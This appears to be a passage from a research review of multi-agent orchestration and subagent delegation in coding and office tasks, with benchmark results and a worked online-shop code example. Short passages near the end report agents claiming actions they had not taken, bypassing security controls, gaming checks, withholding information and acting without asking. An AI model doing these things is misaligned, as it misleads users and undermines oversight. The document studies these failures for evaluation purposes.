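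Delegation should usually go better than this. The agents in *CooperBench* had no orchestrator, and neither received the other's feature description. An orchestrator knows both features and can settle shared decisions before work starts. Khatua and colleagues also chose features that overlap so much that their own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks. A sensible orchestrator would give two such features to one subagent.

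Separate agents are less likely to forget part of the job. *WideSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several code repositories, and the best of seven configurations completed 42.5% of the 120 tasks. Working on the repositories independently recovered some changes that agents had otherwise missed, but did not raise the overall success rate. Agents that worked on the repositories together could use information from one to implement and check changes in another.

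### Game projects with up to 80 agents

Anthropic tested much larger groups in its study of multiagent systems. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a web-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' pull requests were merged into the main version and how much agents worked on files that also contained other agents' code.

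The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but only a small share were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively large amount of shared code.

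A merged change may still not work with the rest of the program. Every model produced poor games, which ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling user interfaces. Agents that keep to separate files avoid conflicting edits, but the code in one file still has to call functions in another. Sonnet 5's result is encouraging because it suggests that agents can share files without constant conflict, but it is not evidence that they agreed on better interfaces between their code.

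Appointing a leader did not solve the problem. Anthropic made one agent the chief executive in some groups and told the others to take assignments from it. Other groups had fixed roles or a general instruction to form teams, but the choice made little difference. An orchestrator may help only if its assignments specify the details that the parts depend on.

Shared habits are a poor substitute for such decisions. The agents' tendency to guess alike helps when interfaces have to match, but it caused a clash in the run where 18 of 30 agents named their branches "mvp-game-loop", because each agent needed a different name.

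Agents cooperated more easily when their work was independent. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. But the sharing group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Sharing therefore didn't clearly save tokens there, but it did no obvious harm either, because missing a flaw in one file did not break another agent's work.

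### An online shop in two parts

Two competent subagents can produce a broken program. In a made-up example, an orchestrator building an online shop asks one subagent to write a stock database and another to write a checkout that reserves the goods before charging the customer. Neither brief names the function that connects the two parts or defines what happens when there is not enough stock.

The first subagent writes a function that returns False if it cannot reserve the goods:

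```python
# stock.py
levels = {"mug": 3}

def reserve(item, quantity):
    if levels.get(item, 0) < quantity:
        return False
    levels[item] -= quantity
    return True
```

The second expects a function with another name, which signals the problem by raising an exception, an error that interrupts the program unless other code handles it:

```python
# checkout.py
def buy(stock, item, quantity, charge):
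    try:
        stock.reserve_item(item, quantity)
    except stock.OutOfStock:
        return "sold out"
    charge(item, quantity)
    return "paid"
```

Both designs are reasonable, and both subagents can report that their tests pass. The stock tests confirm that reserving five mugs returns False. The checkout subagent has no database yet, so it tests its code with a mock, a simple stand-in for the missing part:

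```python
from checkout import buy

class FakeStock:
    class OutOfStock(Exception):
        pass

    def reserve_item(self, item, quantity):
        raise self.OutOfStock

def test_sold_out():
    assert buy(FakeStock(), "mug", 5, charge=print) == "sold out"
```

The test passes because the same subagent wrote both the checkout and the mock database, using the same guesses for each. With the real database, the first purchase crashes because reserve_item does not exist.

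The crash is the less dangerous mistake, because anyone who runs the program will see it. Suppose the checkout subagent had chosen the name reserve. If a customer orders five mugs when there are three, the database returns False, but the checkout ignores the return value and charges for all five. Python reports no error about the missing OutOfStock, because it looks up that name only when an exception occurs. Ordinary purchases would work, so a quick trial of the shop might not reveal the fault.

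The orchestrator could have prevented both mistakes by adding the same lines to each brief:

> stock.py provides reserve(item, quantity). If there is enough stock, it subtracts the quantity and returns nothing. Otherwise it changes nothing and raises stock.OutOfStock.

A subagent may still not follow the interface, so the orchestrator also needs one test that uses the real code from both parts:

```python
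import stock
from checkout import buy

def test_too_many_mugs():
    assert buy(stock, "mug", 5, charge=print) == "sold out"
```

This test fails with the original code because of the missing name. It also fails if only the name is fixed, because the checkout returns "paid". The test has to order more mugs than the shop has in stock, since an order for one mug would not reveal the second fault. Some features can only be tested jointly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes pairs of tasks with only a shared test, because neither agent's part can be evaluated without the other's.

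Both briefs are clear and ask for little, so the cause here is missing information.

### How much a written interface helps

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured the effect of writing such decisions down. Each of 51 tasks was to write a class, a group of functions that share the same data. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves. A single agent wrote the whole class for comparison. These are the shares of tests that the finished classes passed:

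| Description of the class | One agent | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full, without worked examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified, without naming the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The fullest description more than doubled the pair's score. It raised the single agent's score by about the same number of points, so the pair still scored roughly 30 points lower.

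Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look up values by name. These instructions made conflicts likely, and copies of one model without them would agree more often. The pair also could not see the code that sets up the shared data, while the single agent could. Chacón Sartori attributes about 11 points of the gap to this hidden information and 16 to difficulty coordinating.

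In another experiment, two agents each wrote half of a class from only the functions' names and inputs, and a third agent combined the halves. When the third agent had the full description, its classes passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as a single agent's. Adding an automatic list of the conflicts between the two halves did not help. However, the third agent could rewrite any amount of the code, so it may have succeeded by doing most of the job itself.

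## Experiments on building software with subagents

Writing half a class is a good test of whether two pieces of code fit together, but the task is too small to show whether delegation is worth the cost. Lyu and colleagues had agents build complete programs, alone or with subagents, and tracked the score and cost throughout each run.

### Sixty programs, with and without subagents

The experiments used 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it receives a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, called the reference program, and has to write new code that behaves identically. It may run the reference program on any input but may not inspect its internals. The tests in both benchmarks are hidden, so the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished.

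All the main runs used Codex. For the runs with subagents, Lyu and colleagues added one sentence to the task that let the orchestrator delegate independent parts "when useful" and decide how to divide the work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the orchestrator delegated every time, typically to between seven and ten subagents on the same model. The scores below are the average share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed.

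| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

(The costs apply GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to all three models, so they really compare token use.)

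Subagents added between 1.2 and 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. The pairs of agents in *CooperBench* did worse than one agent, so this is a better result, but the gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one task, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%. The median gain with that model was 1.5 points. Subagents scored higher in all four comparisons, so there is probably a small real gain, but a user would have trouble noticing it on any one program.

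Subagents did not reliably save time either. They shortened the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but lengthened the ProgramBench runs with GPT-6 Sol from 18 minutes to 24. The results differ because NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, while ProgramBench's tests run the whole program. On NL2Repo, a module passes as soon as one subagent finishes it, and after five minutes the teams scored 47.2%, compared with 16.9% for the single agents. Nothing passes on ProgramBench until the file that connects the parts exists.

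### The same money

At equal cost, one agent matched or beat the team on both ProgramBench and NL2Repo. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, single GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the teams had no working program. The single agents stayed ahead at every budget up to about $23, four times what they usually spent before stopping. On NL2Repo, single agents led at $3 by 67.1% to 31.5%.

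Using a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the subagents did not change this. The teams scored 65.3% on NL2Repo and 74.0% on ProgramBench, about two points below the single agent in each case. They still cost more than the single agent, at $5.12 and $6.08 respectively. On NL2Repo, the Luna subagents accounted for only 3% of the team's cost, but the orchestrator alone cost 1.6 times as much as the single agent.

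This looks very different from Gu and Lin's result, where handing work to a small model cut the large model's bill to a third. A likely reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol hardly delegated any programming. In one full set of ProgramBench runs, it started 331 subagents running the same model, and only two wrote any part of a program. The rest investigated how the reference program behaved and reported back. If it used Luna the same way, the expensive model was still writing almost all the code and reading the subagents' reports as well.

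Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, using ten tasks from each benchmark and one run per setup. On ProgramBench, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Almost all of the improvement came from three hard tasks, where scores rose by 13 to 19 points. On NL2Repo, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5% because of one task. Its hidden tests relied on helper functions that the benchmark did not supply, and the single agent happened to write all of them.

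Cheap subagents did better here than in Codex. On the nine ProgramBench tasks with a score for every setup, Opus 5.5 averaged 92.3% alone and 95.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the default subagent, at a little under twice the cost. On the tenth task, the team with Haiku cost $160 and never produced a program that would build. These results only partly test cheap subagents, because the orchestrator could override the default and chose Opus for 17 of 32 subagents on one task.

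### Stopping too soon

Subagents helped more with hard tasks on ProgramBench. Lyu and colleagues read the ends of 17 single-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol on 16 of these hard tasks to find out why. Every run stopped just after one of the agent's own checks had passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's checks never connected to a database. On gittype, a typing game for programmers, the agent merged error messages and ordinary output into one stream when it compared its program with the original. It therefore missed that the original sends some messages to the error stream, which caused between 56 and 75 hidden tests to fail.

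If early stopping was the problem, a single agent that checked more should do about as well as a team. To test this, they added an instruction to "probe the reference executable across its whole public interface" before programming, record what it did, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The table gives the average change from a single agent without the instruction, in points:

| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost of subagents | Extra cost of the instruction |
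| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the instruction to a lone agent produced most of the improvement that subagents had, at a fraction of the price. This makes sense, because the subagents had been doing the same probing. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, the lone agent scored 47% without the instruction and 75% with it, while the team scored 77%.

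Results varied a lot around the average, though. The median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, and on one task the score fell by 17. The effect also seems to depend on the surrounding software. Lyu and colleagues tried the same model and instruction in dsh, an agent program from DeepSeek, on four tasks where the instruction had added 12 to 28 points in Codex, and scores did not improve. NL2Repo has no reference program to probe, so they told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. The agent did worse on all four tasks they tried.

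The later models gained little or nothing from the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran fewer comparisons with the reference program when told to probe than it did without that instruction.

The average gain from subagents also shrank, from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, but the decline was concentrated in some of the tasks. The last figure is low partly because of one task, quinn, where a subagent added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds and the team finished 28 points behind the single agent. Without quinn, the average gains are 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9 points. Most of the remaining decline comes from the six hard tasks that were not in the original random sample, where the average gain fell from 15.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the ten that were in the sample, the median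 gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. It seems that the newer models no longer show the very large gains that came from the single agent stopping far too early, but still benefit moderately from subagents on other hard programs.

Newer models also delegate differently. On four of the hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final code, so its results are better evidence about delegated programming than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But switching to the better model improved scores more than adding subagents did. GPT-6.1 Sol alone scored eight points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents, and cost less than a third as much at the same token prices.

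### Starting again with an empty conversation

To test what subagents add when agents don't stop early, Lyu and colleagues ran three hard tasks for much longer: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web page style sheets; and solar, a compiler for Solidity, the language of many blockchain contracts. Whenever an agent stopped, the software told it to continue. Single agents had up to 20 hours, and teams usually had four. The teams also had firmer instructions to use up to 20 subagents aggressively and give each its own module.

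Starting with an empty conversation might help a subagent if the orchestrator's conversation has become a hindrance. The researchers tested this without subagents. They took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and either let the agent continue with its existing conversation or had a new session with an empty conversation take over the code every three hours.

The fresh sessions were ahead after the first hour on all three tasks with both models, usually by about half a point. They finished clearly higher in only one case, GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. In that case, the old session's notes listed one unfinished item, the colouring of code in different languages. The session spent 52 of its next 55 comparisons on that item, though only one of the 173 failing tests concerned it, and passed no more tests than before. Two fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, compared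 37 and 22 different features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests within an hour.

This is similar to what Laban and Hayashi found in chat, except that the agent was stuck on a goal rather than a wrong guess. Clearing the conversation lost little because the code, notes and manual were in files that the agent could read in the next session.

This benefit did not require subagents. When a team took over the same code, the team's score rose sooner than the fresh single sessions' score, but it was no higher at equal cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team scored about 1.5 points lower.

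### One file or many

With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, the single agent reached 75.2% after 20 hours and $260. The team reached 84.0% for the same amount and eventually 91.5% for $1,201. At equal cost, single agents scored 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team, whether or not they restarted with a fresh context.

The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team split its program into 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. The original program has 76 files. Dividing a program this way lets an agent read and change one feature without handling the rest, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that this explains the remaining gap.

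The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other two because it comes from observing the structure of the code, not from changing it. In the closest thing to a test, a single agent received the team's instruction to split the program into modules, but no subagents. It averaged 57.6% on delta after four hours, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for a team, so the instruction accounts for at most about a quarter of the team's lead. The lightningcss result is a counterexample, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote everything in one file and still finished about level with the team.

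The team's broader checking could explain the gap on delta just as well as modular code could. Within an hour, the team had compared 74 of the program's 85 features with the reference program, while the single agent had compared only 31. Telling the two explanations apart would require a test with a single agent that actually wrote modular code.

### How two error checks broke a compiler

On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team finished at 46.0% and the single agent at 66.4%. The team's code had worked but broke partway through. The cause needs close examination because people can easily blame a broken team project on parts that don't fit together.

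A compiler works in stages. The first reads the text of a program, later ones check that it makes sense, and the last ones produce output. Every program passes through the early stages, so a mistake there can break unrelated features. Software engineers call parts that affect each other in this way coupled.

After about an hour, the orchestrator added an error check to the reading stage. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, which occurs in every line that imports another file. The orchestrator then ran 27 tests of its own, but they all used one-line programs, so they could not reveal the fault. About 20 minutes later, it added a second faulty check, to the stage that examines the names in a program. Its stored examples had empty function bodies, so they never reached the new code. Of the tests that had passed at 60 minutes, 160 were failing at 90 minutes, and 157 of those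 still failed at the end.

The orchestrator made both edits itself, during two hours in which its subagents did nothing. A stage that all the parts depended on had become too strict. Mismatched interfaces were not the cause, since the functions had the right names and inputs and the parts were connected correctly. A two-line test program would have caught the problem, but an agreed interface like the one for the online shop would not have. When four new sessions later took over the broken code, each wrote longer examples of its own and ran into the first fault within 4 to 38 minutes.

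The two checks also explain only part of the bad result. The team did not pass 296 of the 434 tests that only the single agent passed at any point in its run. Two repeat runs, which broke less, still finished at 54% and 57%. The task can also benefit from delegation. In a pair of long runs on Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 91.5% on it with subagents and 81.3% alone.

Single agents also break programs by editing shared code. Of the breakages that Lyu and colleagues could trace, such edits caused 15 of 22 in team runs and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. Only six of the 15 in team runs involved code that a subagent had written. Breakages still did more harm in team runs overall, and two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

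Real interface failures did occur elsewhere. In an extra run, a team rebuilt the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of Lua's libraries need access to the core's record of which functions are currently running, but the orchestrator had not provided this access and no subagent was assigned to add it. The missing access accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. In a run on solar with GPT-6.1 Sol, one subagent called another's code with an input it did not accept, and 34 tests failed for 80 minutes until a third subagent fixed the mismatch. In both cases, as in the shop example, the missing information was about how the work in one brief connected to the work in another.

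### Five ways to connect the same agents

Lyu and colleagues let the orchestrator delegate freely, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, fixed how the agents worked together. The 45% threshold that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites comes from this study. The detailed figures here come from its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

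The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five structures on four sets of tasks, and eight of the models on two more sets, for a total of 260 configurations. Tools and task prompts stayed the same throughout. Each team had three working agents. In the independent structure, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the debate structure, they exchanged messages over three rounds. Two more structures added an orchestrator, and in one of these the subagents could also write to each other.

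| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator with subagents that exchange messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The factors in the last column are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work the agents did because of failures in coordination. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents.

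Kim and colleagues attribute the lower factor for orchestrators to the orchestrator checking the subagents' work before combining it. That is plausible, but they deliberately gave the independent structure no way to compare answers, not even a majority vote. The contrast is therefore evidence for comparing results, but little evidence of how well an orchestrator hands out work.

### Where an orchestrator helped

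The overall averages conceal very large differences between tasks. These are the results for a single agent and for an orchestrator with ordinary subagents, averaged over the models:

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
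| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

A financial question is easy to split among subagents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft is a short chain of steps. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. When an orchestrator split the same task, it assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two assignments were unnecessary because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

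Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but the settings they list seem inconsistent with that. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three subagents with three steps each per round, for up to five rounds, could take 45. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from doing more work, as in many of the comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. The losses on Minecraft and the command line are more striking because those teams did worse even though they could take more steps.

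The design may also exaggerate the losses, because it forced every team to use three agents even for a three-step job. When Lyu and colleagues let Opus 5.5 choose how many subagents to use, it started at most two on each of the six easier ProgramBench tasks and scored within two points of a single agent.

### How good the single agent already is

According to Kim and colleagues, a single agent's own score is the best guide to whether a team will help. They fitted an equation to all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to

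0.040 − 0.236z

Here z is how many standard deviations the single agent's score is above the average. The expression is positive for a weak single agent and becomes negative once z passes 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%.

That figure is imprecise. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would move the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The coefficient of −0.236 is statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not after adjusting for the tendency of results from the same set of tasks to be similar (p = 0.105). A related effect, that structures with high error amplification do worse where the single agent is strong, remains significant after this adjustment. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a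 universal scaling principle", which seems right.

The rule correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of the 16 checks (94%) on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, though each set had only 20 tasks. In the averages above, it is more reliable for identifying when a team won't help than when it will. An orchestrator helped on none of the three sets where the single agent scored over 45%. On the three sets below 45%, it helped greatly on one, made no difference on another and hurt performance on the third.

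The equation also correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the results that the researchers held out of the fitting, but those came from the same models and tasks as the rest. For three newer models doing web research, it always predicted that an orchestrator whose subagents exchange messages would be best, and it never was. The newer models did follow the general pattern that models scoring higher alone gain less from a team. GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, gained three points from its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which scored 36% and 34%, each gained 14.

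Several of Lyu and colleagues' results go against the threshold. On lightningcss, for example, Opus 5.5 scored 76.6% alone and 95.2% with subagents. A whole program offers more independent work than a bug fix, but the team also spent four times as much money. When spending was equal, Lyu and colleagues' single agents usually did about as well as teams, too. A team therefore adds little to a strong single agent at equal cost, but on a large, hard task, a user willing to pay several times more may still get a better program.

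### Neither study varied the briefs

In both studies, the orchestrator wrote its own briefs, and nobody rated them or replaced them with better ones, so it is unclear from the scores whether a team failed because of its briefs or because the task could not be split up. With GPT-5.6 Sol, bad briefs would have done limited harm, because most subagents only reported on a program that the orchestrator could run itself.

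The nearest thing to evidence is a small experiment in which Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research:

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The first column is lower in every row, which suggests that the model doing the work matters more than the model describing it. If poor briefs were the main limit, and stronger models wrote better ones, that column should be higher. But differences of two to five points on 100 questions could easily be chance. An orchestrator also judges and combines the answers, so a weak one may fail at those tasks rather than at writing briefs. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that stronger models did not reliably write better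 guidance files, so the assumption that they write better briefs may be wrong.

Lan and colleagues' search experiment, for all that it changed besides the briefs, came closer to testing them than either study of software.

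## Records of real runs and reports from builders

A test score can show that a team of agents failed, but not which agent had the missing fact or what that agent did with it. Finding that out requires reading the transcripts, which several research groups have done. Companies that build agents have also described what went wrong in their systems and what they changed.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

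Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began with more than 150 transcripts from five open-source systems. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents playing roles such as programmer and tester. The annotators had no list of categories at the start, so they wrote down whatever went wrong, compared notes, and sorted the problems into kinds of failure.

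Three annotators then applied the first version of the list to the same five transcripts and hardly agreed. Their score on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24. They rewrote the definitions together and tried again on two fresh sets of five, where they reached 0.92 and 0.84. OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.77 against the human labels, labelled the rest of a collection that grew to over 200 transcripts. These were the resulting shares:

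| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying a role (0.5%) |
| Coordination | 36.9% | Acting against its own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent (0.2%) |
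| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

In a later version of the paper, with many more transcripts, the three categories have about 44, 32 and 24%.

Nearly two-thirds of the failures in the first row are repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, which can also happen with a single agent. The row also includes agents that disobey a perfectly clear requirement, so it doesn't show that four failures in ten come from badly written instructions. In the second row, acting against one's own reasoning doesn't require a second agent either. The failures that most resemble a bad hand-off are failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent, which together make up about 13% of all failures.

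One published example also shows how the choice of label can change the apparent cause of a failure. A supervisor told a subagent to log in to a phone app with an email address and a password. The subagent read in the app's documentation that the username is the account's phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor did not ask what form the username should take, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues label this as withheld information, but the supervisor's brief also gave the wrong username, and the subagent used it despite having just read the correct format. A better brief, a more careful subagent or a fuller report would each have solved the problem.

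Another example is evidence that the wording of the instructions was not the problem. ChatDev had to write a version of Wordle, a word game with a new word every day, but its program used a small fixed list of words. The researchers then stated explicitly that the program should have no fixed word bank. ChatDev used a fixed list again and introduced new errors.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev without changing the model (GPT-4o) or the user requests. Better descriptions of the agents' roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points on a set of simple programs such as chess and Sudoku. An extra step that checked the program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. ChatDev's existing reviewers had mostly checked superficial things, like whether the code compiled, and had approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves.

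Judging by the percentages, the test probably used 32 programs, in which case the first repair fixed three of them and the second fixed five. That is too few to show that checking matters more than instructions. Most of ChatDev's programs still failed, and the models are old.

### Eleven agents in a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on office work that no single agent could do. The simulated company has eleven agents in six departments, and each agent can use only its own role's tools and shared ones such as email. If a customer's complaint requires a change to the code, the support agent has to write to a developer agent, which sees only what the message contains. The user's request goes to one agent, which has to work out whom to involve.

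Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing the company's records and 100 require a decision under its policies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, completing 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 42%.

Yu and colleagues found three recurring faults in how the agents delegated. Agents sometimes failed to hand over a part of the job that belonged to another department, sometimes handed it over but left out information, and sometimes delegated before the work that the next agent needed was ready. The receiving agents lacked the text of an article, a file, a business record or a branch of code, and could not have succeeded however capable they were.

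Either of the last two faults can cause a missing branch. If the branch exists but the brief doesn't name it, adding the name fixes the problem. If the developer agent hasn't created the branch yet, even a brief with the correct name fails, and the orchestrator has to wait. The subagent can't find the branch in either case, so it would help if it reported whether it had no name or had one that matched no branch.

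Yu and colleagues checked that every value needed for the correct tool calls could be recovered from the user's instruction. So when a later agent lacked one of these values, an agent before it had failed to pass it on.

Another comparison in the study comes close to separating the effect of who writes an instruction from the effect of who reads it. The agent that maintains the company's help articles did worst of the eight operations agents, but it did considerably better when it received the user's instruction directly than when it worked from another agent's message near the end of a chain. Since the agent and its tools were the same in both cases, the messages it received from other agents seem to have hurt its performance. However, jobs at the start and end of a chain may differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model-written briefs.

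Another argument in the paper is weaker. Strong models often succeed at more than 80% of the individual roles but at far fewer whole tasks, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the trouble lies between agents. But ordinary mistakes by individual agents would be likely to produce a large gap too, because a task counts as complete only if every agent in it succeeds. If three agents each succeed 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the whole task succeeds 51% of the time (0.8³), even if every hand-off is perfect.

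Many of the failures had little to do with briefs. In the tasks with several stages, GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages but only 5% of the whole tasks, largely because it failed at the final emails and meetings. For example, agents confused an account key with an email address, or mistook a phrase referring to a chat channel for the channel's name. In another common failure, an agent that had to update a record searched for it by the wrong field, found nothing, and created a new one, which left the company with two records, one of them out of date. It would have been better to report the failed search, but models often fill gaps instead, as Ji and colleagues found with vague maintenance requests.

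### The same complaints when people write the request

If these faults came from the way models write briefs, they should be rare when a person gives the instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents. With the help of a model, they found 6,623 separate complaints in 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling a job.

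The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. One user's agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Users also complained that agents ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from an agreed plan (11.5%), reported actions they had not taken (10.3%), did work outside the task (7.5%), stopped before finishing (4.5%) and took serious steps without asking (4.2%). Most of these problems have counterparts in the transcripts that Cemri and colleagues read, so endless repetition, disobedience and failure to ask evidently also occur when people write the briefs.

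The posts can't show whether the faults are equally common with both kinds of author, because the shares are shares of complaints, and people complain about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues demonstrated this with a survey of 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers. Each participant read short scenarios of five faults and said whether they had experienced them:

| Fault | Share of Reddit complaints | Participants who had experienced it |
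| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Satisfying a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 faults, the Reddit and survey rankings had almost no correlation (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Participants' memories were no better a guide, since nobody mentioned flattery when describing a failure of their own before reading the scenarios. The faults that participants rated as most serious were also those they considered hardest to notice, so the survey will have missed some serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control without the user finding out.

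Mittal and colleagues also define a fault in a way that blames the agent, since they counted behaviour that departed from the user's expectations. They note that people usually delegate in brief, incomplete instructions. If a user wrote "clean this up" and the agent deleted too much, they would count the complaint as work outside the task, even though a person given the same instruction might have made the same mistake. The posts are therefore little help in dividing responsibility between the user and the agent.

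### Errors in runs that succeeded

Another weakness of labels from failed runs is that successful runs may contain the same errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked this for debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers over several rounds. They compared their failed debates with 500 that ended in the right answer. A model labelled the successful debates without being told how they had ended, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

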